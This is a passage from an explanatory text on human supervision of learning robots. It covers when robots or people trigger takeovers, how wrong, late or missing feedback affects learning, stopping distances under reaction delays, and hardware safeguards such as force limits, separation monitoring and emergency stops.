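The rule combines two measurements:

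- **Novelty.** Several copies of the policy learn from different samples of the teacher's actions. The novelty of a state is how much they disagree about what to do there, much like the uncertainty in WHIRL's world model.
- **Risk.** Another network estimates the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task from here. The risk is 1 minus that estimate.

The second measurement is for familiar places where a small error ruins the attempt. A robot lowering a ring over a peg reaches the peg on every attempt, so its position there is not novel, but the robot may still need help.

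With a budget of 1%, the program sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. If the robot has visited 1,000 states, the 10 with the highest risk lie above the risk threshold. The teacher gets control when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold, so the actual rate of requests can approach 2%. In the simulated experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of time steps and risk in 0.79%. The robot takes control back only when its proposed actions are close to the teacher's and the risk is below its median. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth rapidly.

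The budget limits the teacher's work, but it does not depend on how dangerous the task is. If 5% of the states on the landing are dangerous, a threshold that flags the riskiest 1% will miss most of them. If the landing had no stairs, the robot would still call the teacher about as often.

"Risk" here also means the risk of not finishing, for any reason. Because the estimated probability of finishing is discounted, the risk depends on how far away the goal is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 100 steps has an estimate of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and so a risk of 0.63. A robot one step from the goal with a 30% chance of breaking something on the way would have a risk of only about 0.3.

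Hoque and colleagues tested the method on the ring and peg in simulation. The table shows how often the robot succeeded without help after training and how much help it received during training, averaged over successful attempts.

| Who starts a takeover | Success alone | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (imitation of demonstrations) | 24/100 | – | – |
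| The person | 57/100 | 1.5 | 20 |
| The robot, by novelty only | 49/100 | 1.0 | 8 |
| The robot, by risk only | 49/100 | 0.8 | 35 |
| The robot, by both | 73/100 | 0.9 | 44 |

The robot learned more when it decided when to ask for help than when the person decided when to step in. However, the person also performed twice as many actions per attempt when the robot asked, because each takeover lasted longer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples rather than better timing. On a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs, the two methods used nearly equal amounts of human help and produced nearly equal results. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts when it had decided when to ask and in 10 of 15 when the person had decided when to step in.

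The strongest argument for letting the robot ask for help comes from a study in which ten people each looked after three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, and the participants played a memory game between requests. When the participants had no game but had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, because one person can't watch three robots properly.

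But a robot that asks also has to wait. On average, each robot stood idle for 26 of the 350 time steps while the person was busy with the game or another robot. Waiting is fine for a robot that can stop where it is, but not for one already sliding towards the stairs. None of these experiments counted accidents.

### Letting the person choose the moment

People may know better than the robot when something feels wrong. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues tested this with evaluative feedback in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates in a simulated workshop, while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, crossing the paths of two other robots. The participants gave the humanoid a thumbs up or thumbs down in answer to the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other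 actors?"

One group of 23 people could open the question whenever they liked by pressing a button. For the other 21, it appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. Afterwards, both groups filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

| | Person chose the moment | Program prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Positive ratings | 78% | 93% |
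| Change in the log-odds of a positive rating per unit of perceived safety | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that Coroiu and colleagues fitted to the ratings. The self-timed ratings tracked how safe people felt, but the prompted ones hardly did. If one person in the self-timed group gives 78% positive ratings, the model predicts that someone who felt one unit less safe on the normalised scale would give about 55%. In the prompted group, the same difference would leave the share at about 93%. The difference between the two slopes is 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

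A robot trained on the prompted ratings would have had almost twice as much data, but would have learned from it that nearly everything it did was fine. The extra ratings took participants no measurable effort, so a designer who looked only at the amount of feedback and the workload would have chosen prompting, the worse method.

The evidence on physical danger is much weaker, too weak to support conclusions about collisions. Coroiu and colleagues measured danger by how close the robot had come to colliding with the participant in the five seconds before each rating. They suggest that self-timed ratings were more sensitive to danger, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.35, which includes zero. The direction is also odd. If a thumbs up counts as 1 in this model, as it seems to in the other one, greater danger went with slightly fewer positive ratings in the prompted group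 and slightly more in the self-timed group.

The prompts were also not very good. They appeared just after the robot had finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robot always stopped within a metre of others, so the distance was in a sense always "sufficient". Prompting after every third crate resembles Clouse's rule of asking at a fixed rate. A robot that asked right after a near miss might get much more honest answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

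People who decide for themselves when to give feedback may never give any. The averages don't reflect this risk, because Coroiu and colleagues excluded the four of the original 48 participants who gave no feedback. They don't report which group those four were in, but it is much easier to stay silent when nobody asks for feedback. If all four were in the self-timed group, about one in seven people in that group would have taught the robot nothing.

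The study did not train a robot. Its simulated robot followed the game engine's ordinary navigation program regardless of people's feedback, so the experiment tests the quality of the feedback and not what an agent would learn from it. The participants were staff at two sites of a German research institute, not warehouse workers. There is little other research to compare the study with. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies, published from 2020 to 2025, in which robots learned from real people's feedback, and only one had measured how safe people felt.

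### Letting a second program step in

In the third arrangement, a program watches the robot. Deng, Gao and colleagues (June 2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most takeovers during robot training are unrelated to danger. The operator loses patience because the robot is stuck or trying something useless. Their program is meant to handle these cases.

It needs a measure of progress, so Deng and colleagues first trained a network on recordings of successful and failed attempts. The network learned to give each camera image a value V, which rises from 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at the end and stays near 0 in a failed one. A low value alone is no reason to step in, because every attempt starts low, and the value can dip briefly while the arm adjusts its grip. The program looks at the last eight changes in value, ΔV, and adds up how far each fell short of an expected gain of 0.005:

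$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

Older changes count for less, and the factor in front shrinks R as the robot nears the end of the task. If V is now 0.4 and has not changed for eight steps, R is 0.6 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.017. If V has instead been rising by 0.01 per step, R is −0.017. By the published formula, the program steps in when its prediction of R reaches zero, which happens when V has recently been rising by less than 0.005 per step, compared with about 0.024 per step in a successful attempt that takes 42 steps.

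The program then has to get the robot out of trouble. It stores 120 to 240 examples per task, each pairing a state from an earlier attempt with a better state reached later in the same attempt. It finds the example most like the present situation and takes the better state as its target. A separate policy, trained to imitate the recorded movements between paired states, moves the arm towards the target for eight steps. The main agent also learns from this movement. The person stays ready to take over if the robot does something unsafe or gets into a situation that is new to the program.

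Deng and colleagues added the program to HIL-SERL, the takeover system from the previous section, and compared HIL-SERL with and without it on five tasks with a real arm. With the program, the takeover rate fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of time steps. This 57% reduction is large, and the rate fell on every task. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, a gain of 7 percentage points (the paper gives the relative increase, 8.6%). With 20 test attempts per task, that is 81 versus 88 successes out of 100, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

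The October successor, *UniIntervene++*, treats the choice of who controls the robot as a learning problem in its own right. The June program learned when to step in before the robot started practising, and never changed. The new one learns action values for three options while the robot trains:

- **Leave the policy in control** for a limited time.
- **Correct the path** by steering towards a nearby point on a successful demonstration.
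- **Run a written plan** made of simple movements and gripper commands, based on where the cameras locate the objects.

Each option receives the task's reward, minus a small penalty for using help and for taking a long time. Because the helpers work well from the start, a program like this could easily come to rely on them and miss later improvements in the policy. It therefore lets the policy run without help for a stretch at regular intervals. These stretches get longer if the robot makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, and shorter if it strays. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

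The two papers each compared their method with earlier ones. Three of the five tasks were the same.

| Paper | Method | Average success (%) | Average takeover rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | HIL-SERL | 81 | 34.3 |
| June | HIL-SERL with a failure predictor | 77 | 24.6 |
| June | UniIntervene | 88 | 14.6 |
| October | HIL-SERL | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| October | AutoSERL (from Liu et al.) | 73.7 | 14.3 |
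| October | UniIntervene | 83.7 | 18.8 |
| October | UniIntervene++ | 89.7 | 0.8 |

In the October comparison, UniIntervene was no more successful than HIL-SERL, so its advantage in June may have been luck or may depend on the tasks. It saved the operator a lot of work in both comparisons.

The new program had a takeover rate of only 0.8%, but automatic helpers and the person together controlled the robot for 56% of the time steps. The written plan was essential. On the two tasks where the researchers removed both the plan and human help, success fell to zero. Somebody has to write that plan for each task, so part of the saving comes from supplying human knowledge before training instead of during it.

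### Danger and lack of progress

Deng and colleagues say that their program checks whether an attempt is gaining value, not whether the next state is safe. Suppose the parcel robot takes a shortcut along the edge of the stairs. Its value rises steadily as it approaches the far end, so the program does not step in before the robot falls. Now suppose the robot stops to let a child go past. Its value stays flat for eight steps, so the program steers it towards a state further along the landing, where the child is.

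The value network could learn something about danger if the recordings contained accidents, but somebody would first have to let the robot fall. The network gives a low value to whatever is typical of failed attempts, so if many of those ended on the stairs, it would give the edge a low value.

*UniIntervene++* has no separate measure of danger either. Its regular tests of the unaided policy come closest to one, because they end if the robot strays far from the demonstrated path. Similarly, García and Fernández's agent called for help when it was far from any familiar state. Neither paper reports how many accidents or near misses happened during training.

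A second program could watch for danger if it learned from people's judgements of danger, like the blockers trained on human labels. WHIRL's forecast of takeovers also covers whatever dangers make its operator step in. With the two UniIntervene programs, a person still has to watch for danger, and this may become harder. On the October study's USB task, the person controlled the robot for about 1% of a 29-minute training run, or roughly 17 seconds. For the rest of the run, the operator had almost nothing to do but still had to watch in case the robot did something unsafe, and people find it hard to stay alert under those conditions.

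## Wrong, late and missing feedback

All these methods depend on people to recognise danger and signal it in time, or on programs trained on people's judgements. But people press the wrong button, press the right one late, or look away and press nothing. Some of these failures only slow learning, while others let an accident happen or teach the robot that a dangerous action is fine.

### Inconsistent signals

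Suppose the parcel robot's teacher has marked "forward" at the top step as wrong three times and, by mistake, as right once. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, give a rule for how much the robot should believe. Each signal is a statement that the action was right or wrong, and each statement is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is

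$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The robot starts at 50%, or even odds. Each approval multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), and each disapproval divides them by the same number. With C at 0.8 that number is 4, so two more approvals than disapprovals make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%. With C at 0.55, the same margin raises the probability only to 60%. With C at 0.5 the teacher is guessing, so the feedback doesn't change the odds.

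The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience. In the example, Δ for "forward" is −2. Suppose the teacher has also approved "left" once and never judged "right", and the robot has no experience of its own there. The robot then drives forward 4% of the time if C is 0.8 and 28% of the time if C is 0.55.

Griffith and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, varying how often the teacher gave feedback and how often it was correct. In eight tests, the agent never did noticeably worse than one without a teacher. Three alternatives that turned the feedback into numerical values each did noticeably worse at least once. However, the program used the true value of C, which the designer of a real robot has to guess.

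Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, set C to 0.7 and used feedback from 26 volunteers, who judged recorded Pac-Man games. The agents averaged 462 points per game on one board and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 without a teacher. Agents taught by a program with a winning strategy averaged 444 and 372, less than those taught by people. The program marked every departure from its own strategy as wrong, whereas people recognised several good ways to play.

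The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, because a teacher who has misjudged an action once may misjudge it again. Suppose the teacher stands where the top step is out of sight and approves "forward" four times. With C at 0.8, the robot becomes 99.6% certain that "forward" is right. But all four approvals come from the same blind spot, so they provide no more evidence than one, and the robot should be only 80% certain. Adding a second teacher in the same place would increase the false certainty. A designer can reduce the problem by giving less weight to repeated signals about the same state, or by getting a judgement from someone watching from a different position.

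The formula also ignores the order of the signals. If a teacher approves of passing 20 cm from the stairs in the first hour and disapproves in the second, the signals cancel out and the robot's estimate returns to 50%. COACH handles this better when the teacher is becoming stricter as the robot improves.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) looked for such inconsistency in people's ratings of agents in simulated games. In two of three games, people gave very different ratings to stretches of play that were similar according to an image-recognition network. The ratings were therefore inconsistent, but this doesn't show that standards had shifted, since careless rating could produce much the same pattern. The method learns from preferences between behaviours instead of the raw ratings. Comparing two stretches of play from the same few minutes is less sensitive to a standard that drifts over an hour.

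### More praise than punishment

Some errors in feedback are systematic. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), the first study with Sophie's Kitchen, found that 69.8% of people's rewards were positive on average. Most players already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that players were simply praising her improvement.

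Some players said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people gave up on punishment because Sophie did not immediately react to it. This lack of reaction was one reason the team later added the undo behaviour.

A single value of C is misleading when the teacher is generous. Suppose the teacher approves 90% of right actions but also 40% of wrong ones, so C averages 0.75. The robot passes close to the stairs twice and gets one approval and one disapproval. The formula gives a 50% probability that passing so close is right. But this teacher is only 2.25 times as likely to approve a right action as a wrong one, and six times as likely to disapprove of a wrong action as a right one, so the correct probability is 27%.

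Disapproval from a teacher who rarely gives it is a strong warning, and a program that weights praise and punishment equally gives that warning too little weight. The designer can correct this by estimating the reliability of praise and punishment separately, for example in a short session where the designer already knows which actions are right.

### What silence can mean

On average, the volunteers in Cederborg's experiment gave no feedback for 30% of the actions. Silence may mean that the action was safe, that the teacher didn't notice the danger, or that the teacher wasn't watching.

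Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that the meaning of silence depends on the teacher's habits. They classified 227 online sessions in which people trained a virtual agent. In 125 sessions, the person usually rewarded correct actions but stayed silent after incorrect ones, so silence suggested a mistake. In only 6, the person usually punished incorrect actions but stayed silent after correct ones. In 93, the person usually responded to both, and in 3 the person rarely responded at all.

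Their model gives the probability of silence after a right and a wrong action:

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ +\varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu_+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

Here ε is the probability that the teacher misjudges the action, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the probabilities that the teacher stays silent after judging it right and wrong, respectively. The table uses ε = 0.05 and assumes that right and wrong actions are equally common. The last row extends the model to a teacher who looks away half the time.

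| Teacher | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Chance that an action met with silence was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9) | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Mostly punishes (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1) | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly punishes, looks away half the time | 93% | 57% | 62% |

Loftin and colleagues built algorithms that use a teacher's habits to interpret the teacher's silence, and one of the algorithms can work out those habits during training. In their online studies, these algorithms learned from less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a number.

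Telling people how the agent will interpret silence does not reliably improve their feedback. Cederborg and colleagues told half their volunteers that the agent would take silence as approval, and this made the feedback less useful. Yet treating silence as approval did improve the agent's scores when they used feedback given without that instruction. They caution that the recorded games contained mostly sensible moves, so approving of everything was better than disapproving of everything. A robot that has just started exploring makes far fewer sensible moves.

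Even an attentive teacher misses some dangers. A teacher who catches 95% of dangerous moments will miss an average of 10 if training contains 200 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035%. The teacher would need to catch 99.65% of dangerous moments to have a 50% chance of catching them all. If the program counts silence as approval, as CEILing does, each missed danger that doesn't end in an accident teaches it that the action was safe.

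One remedy for missing feedback is to make the robot stop when it receives no signal. With a *dead-man switch*, the robot moves only while the person holds a button down, so it stops if they walk off. But a person can hold the button while looking out of the window, so the switch shows only that somebody is there, not that they are paying attention.

### How far a robot travels during a delay

Crediting a late signal to an earlier action helps the robot learn the right lesson, but the signal may come after the accident has already happened. How far the robot travels before it stops depends on how long the person takes to react, the robot takes to register the command, and the brakes take to work.

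*Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* quotes an average human reaction time of 0.25 seconds to something seen. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot took 0.1 seconds to react to a stop command. Suppose the parcel robot has the same delay and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With speed v and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

$$d=v\,(0.25+0.1)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

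| | At 25 cm/s | At walking pace, 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| While the person reacts | 6 cm | 35 cm |
| While the robot reacts | 3 cm | 14 cm |
| While it brakes | 2 cm | 49 cm |
| Total | 10 cm | 98 cm |
| Total if the person needs another second | 35 cm | 2.4 m |

The faster robot moves 5.6 times as fast but travels more than nine times as far before it stops, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. When a robot moves at walking pace, even a perfectly attentive teacher has to react about a metre before it reaches the stairs.

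The last row may be closer to real supervision, because the quarter-second is an average for a simple response and a teacher also has to decide whether the movement is dangerous. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides the response into perceiving the movement, deciding and moving the hand to the stop button. Perceiving alone typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds.

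Driving slowly near hazards is the most effective remedy. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, modelled how far a robot travels after an unexpected movement before a person stops it, and recommended a limit of 17 cm/s for people working close to a robot without a dead-man switch, instead of the 25 cm/s in the American standard of the time. Alarms can also help a little. People react to a sound in about 0.17 seconds and to a touch in about 0.15 seconds. A vibrating joystick could save 0.1 seconds, or 14 cm at walking pace.

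The learning program can add its own delay. In an experiment in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018), a robot arm moved down towards an egg, and the agent had to learn to stop it when a person pressed a button. The person tried to stop the arm as close to the egg as possible. With an ordinary algorithm, the arm kept moving after the press for roughly as long as a learning update took, including an added delay of 0.05 seconds. A reactive version of the algorithm responded almost immediately.

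Only four people took part, but the delay comes from the order in which the program runs its steps. At walking pace, the parcel robot travels another 7 cm in 0.05 seconds. A stop button should therefore act directly on the motors, without waiting for the agent to process the signal.

### Corrections that make poor examples

A teacher who takes over in time may still steer badly. Three recent methods are designed to let a robot learn from takeovers without copying the teacher's mistakes, and all three have results on real robot arms.

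The first is SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*. Its main idea is to trust people where they are consistent. From demonstrations and takeovers, a network learns the person's average action in each state and how much their actions vary. Learning then has to satisfy the constraint

$$\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

where π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) is the person's average action, σ_β(s) is the spread of the person's actions, and κ sets how strict the constraint is. If the teacher always turns left in the same way at the top step, the spread is small and the robot has to do nearly the same. If the teacher passes a doormat sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the spread is large and the robot can choose its own route.

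To enforce the constraint, another network learns a weight λ for each state. The policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2\Big]$$

When λ is 3, imitation gets three quarters of the weight and the action value gets one quarter. λ rises while the robot's actions differ too much from the person's and falls once they are close enough. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled at about 0.3, which gives imitation less than a quarter of the weight.

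SiLRI's team tested it on eight tasks with two types of arm. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. In the tests below, the arm made 15 attempts per task without help, first under normal conditions and then while someone moved the object.

| Task | HIL-SERL (%) | SiLRI (%) | HIL-SERL, object moved (%) | SiLRI, object moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93 | 100 | 33 | 93 |
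| Push a T-shaped block | 27 | 67 | 20 | 47 |
| Hang up a decorative knot | 0 | 100 | 0 | 53 |
| Pick up a spoon | 47 | 87 | 27 | 80 |

The team also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push the block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% late in training with either operator. Pure imitation averaged 63% after an hour and depended much more on who was teaching. The comparison included only one operator of each kind, so these results are preliminary.

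A consistent teacher can still be wrong. If a teacher always brakes too late at the stairs, SiLRI would hold the robot to the late braking. SiLRI also constrains the robot least where people's actions vary most. That makes sense for a fiddly job such as getting a knot onto a hook, but people may also react erratically in an emergency, and the robot would then have the most freedom in a dangerous situation.

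Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use each takeover as a comparison instead of an example to copy. The program stores the person's action and the action the robot had proposed, then moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. A *gate*, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly it does this in each state. Where a person has taken over, the gate's target is

$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_{\text{person}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

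where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the person's old action has a value of 0.9 and the robot's current action has a value of 0.5, the target is 0.6. If the robot has learned something better and the values are reversed, it is 0.4. In states from the robot's own driving, the program pushes the gate towards zero, so the person's influence fades where the robot no longer needs help.

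Success earns a reward of 1 in these tasks, so action values rarely differ by more than about 1. The target therefore stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73, and a bad correction still has some influence even after the robot has found a better action.

Mo and colleagues compared their method with others on three tasks with a real robot arm. The last row shows the results for a kind of correction that matters for safety, in which the teacher only moved the arm away from danger and did not help with the task.

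| Success without help (%) | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Push a ball | 36 | 46 | 70 |
| Move a sandbag | 16 | 66 | 68 |
| Move a sandbag, corrections only lead to safety | – | 30 | 52 |

A frightened teacher may well correct the parcel robot this way, pulling it back from the stairs without showing it where to go. Both methods did worse with such corrections, but SiLRI lost more than half its success rate because it imitates the retreat. OHP-RL also imitates it to some extent, but gives the rejected action equal weight in the comparison.

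In the bell task, the arm had to come down from above because hitting the bell from the side could tip it over. The gate was highest near the bell, where an approach from the side was most likely to go wrong. A policy trained without the comparisons often moved sideways there. This suggests that the robot learned something about a physical hazard, although Mo and colleagues report only success rates, not how many bells were knocked over.

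*Q-OIL* uses takeovers in a third way, as hints about what to explore. Every corrective action earns a small bonus, but the program leaves the bonus out when it passes values back to earlier steps. Otherwise, the robot would learn to value the mistake that led to the takeover. On three tasks with a real robot arm, success was 10 to 50% higher than with other methods, and people had to do almost 30% less. After a bad correction, the robot would try that action more often for a while and would then have to unlearn it from ordinary rewards. This is acceptable if the action is only slow, but not if it is dangerous.

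Even a good correction can be ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The movement also changes the arm's posture and takes it away from the edge of the table, so the robot can learn the wrong reason for the correction.

Their remedy is to replay the robot's movement unchanged while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving the laptop makes it acceptable, the laptop was the reason for the objection. When a cup stood beside the laptop, none of their programs could infer from corrections to the arm that only the laptop mattered. One of them came close when it was given edits to the scene instead. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so we don't yet know whether other people would find this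 natural.

### Tired or trusting supervisors

The calculation with a 95% catch rate assumed that the rate stays constant, but a teacher may do worse in the third hour than in the first. The reported results of the training experiments described so far don't include data on how reaction times or missed dangers changed during a session, which a designer would need to know.

The available evidence is indirect. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) notes that awkward teaching arrangements can cause fatigue and loss of focus. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites an experiment in which people had less trust and a higher workload when the robot was less accurate. A learning robot is usually least accurate at the start, so teachers probably work hardest then. As it improves, they may trust it more and watch less closely, just when its mistakes have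 become rare and hard to anticipate.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) measured when people step in to help a robot. They had 27 people watch the same recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could help once per tunnel by setting a new destination. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some experience and the 5 with a lot. Jiang and colleagues explain that people who knew the robot gave it more time to solve its own problems.

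Waiting makes sense when the robot is stuck in a tunnel, because a few more seconds do little harm. If experienced teachers were equally patient with a robot approaching the stairs, their confidence could cause an accident. The experiment didn't test this, since in most of its failures the robot just got stuck, and it didn't measure fatigue either. It shows that a blocker or takeover forecast trained on an expert's timing may step in later than one trained on a novice's. WHIRL has the same dependence on operator habits.

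A robot can also rely too much on its teacher. SiLRI's team found that the policy learned less efficiently when the teacher stepped in at every small mistake, because it came to depend on the help.

Designers can measure a supervisor's attention by staging mock hazards during training, such as sending the robot towards a strip of tape that represents the stairs. A supervisor who starts to miss these hazards needs a break.

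### Safeguards that need no feedback

If a second safeguard stops 90% of the dangers the teacher misses, the average number of accidents in 200 dangerous moments falls from 10 to one, and the chance of having none rises from 0.0035% to 37%. These figures assume that the safeguard fails for different reasons from the teacher. A blocker trained on the teacher's labels may share the teacher's blind spots, but a force sensor does not.

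*Force limits* stop the robot when it pushes too hard. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote-controlled robot whose arms measure the torque in every joint and stop immediately if something unexpected happens. A force limit reduces the harm of a collision but cannot prevent the first contact.

*Workspace limits* keep the robot inside a fixed region. When SiLRI's arm learned to close a bin, its hand had to stay inside a box of about 21 by 22 by 19 cm. The limit didn't apply to rotation, so the hand could still twist into a harmful position.

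*Separation monitoring* stops the robot before a person can reach it. In *Safe physical HRI*, the robot needed 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 85 cm in that time, so the system has to trigger the stop at least that far away, plus the distance the robot itself travels. A simple installation uses a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone crosses a beam. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), systems that continuously track a person's position can let the robot keep working when the person is only about 20 cm away.

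All this protection takes some time. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) surrounds each part of the robot with a stop zone that grows as that part speeds up. Production took 11% longer than it would have without any safety stops, which seems a modest delay.

An *emergency stop* bypasses the learning program, but a person still has to press it, so it has the same problems of delay and inconsistency as any other human signal. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes people holding stop buttons while dancers moved beside robot arms. In one scene, the operator watched intently with a hand over the button and pressed it only when the arm came close to a dancer's thigh. One participant remarked that different people would stop the robot at different points.

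Stopping can itself be dangerous. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. It lists the three kinds of stop in the standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. If the parcel robot's brakes need electricity, a category 0 stop near the stairs would let it roll over the edge. *Physical AI* recommends that a robot have a safe way to wait if a person may take longer to respond than the situation allows.

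ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its current edition, from 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It requires an emergency stop and a separate protective stop, which devices such as light curtains can trigger. When a person steers the robot by hand in the reduced-speed mode, it may move only while the person holds an enabling switch and at no more than 25 cm/s, which is still faster than Beauchamp's recommendation. The 2025 edition also includes rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, including separation monitoring and limits on force, that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

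A parcel robot in a house falls outside ISO 10218, but its designer can follow the same principle. A downward-facing distance sensor wired to the brakes would stop the robot at the stairs regardless of what the policy had learned or where the teacher was looking. With the delay and brakes assumed above, the sensor would have to detect the edge 4 cm ahead at 25 cm/s and 63 cm ahead at walking pace.
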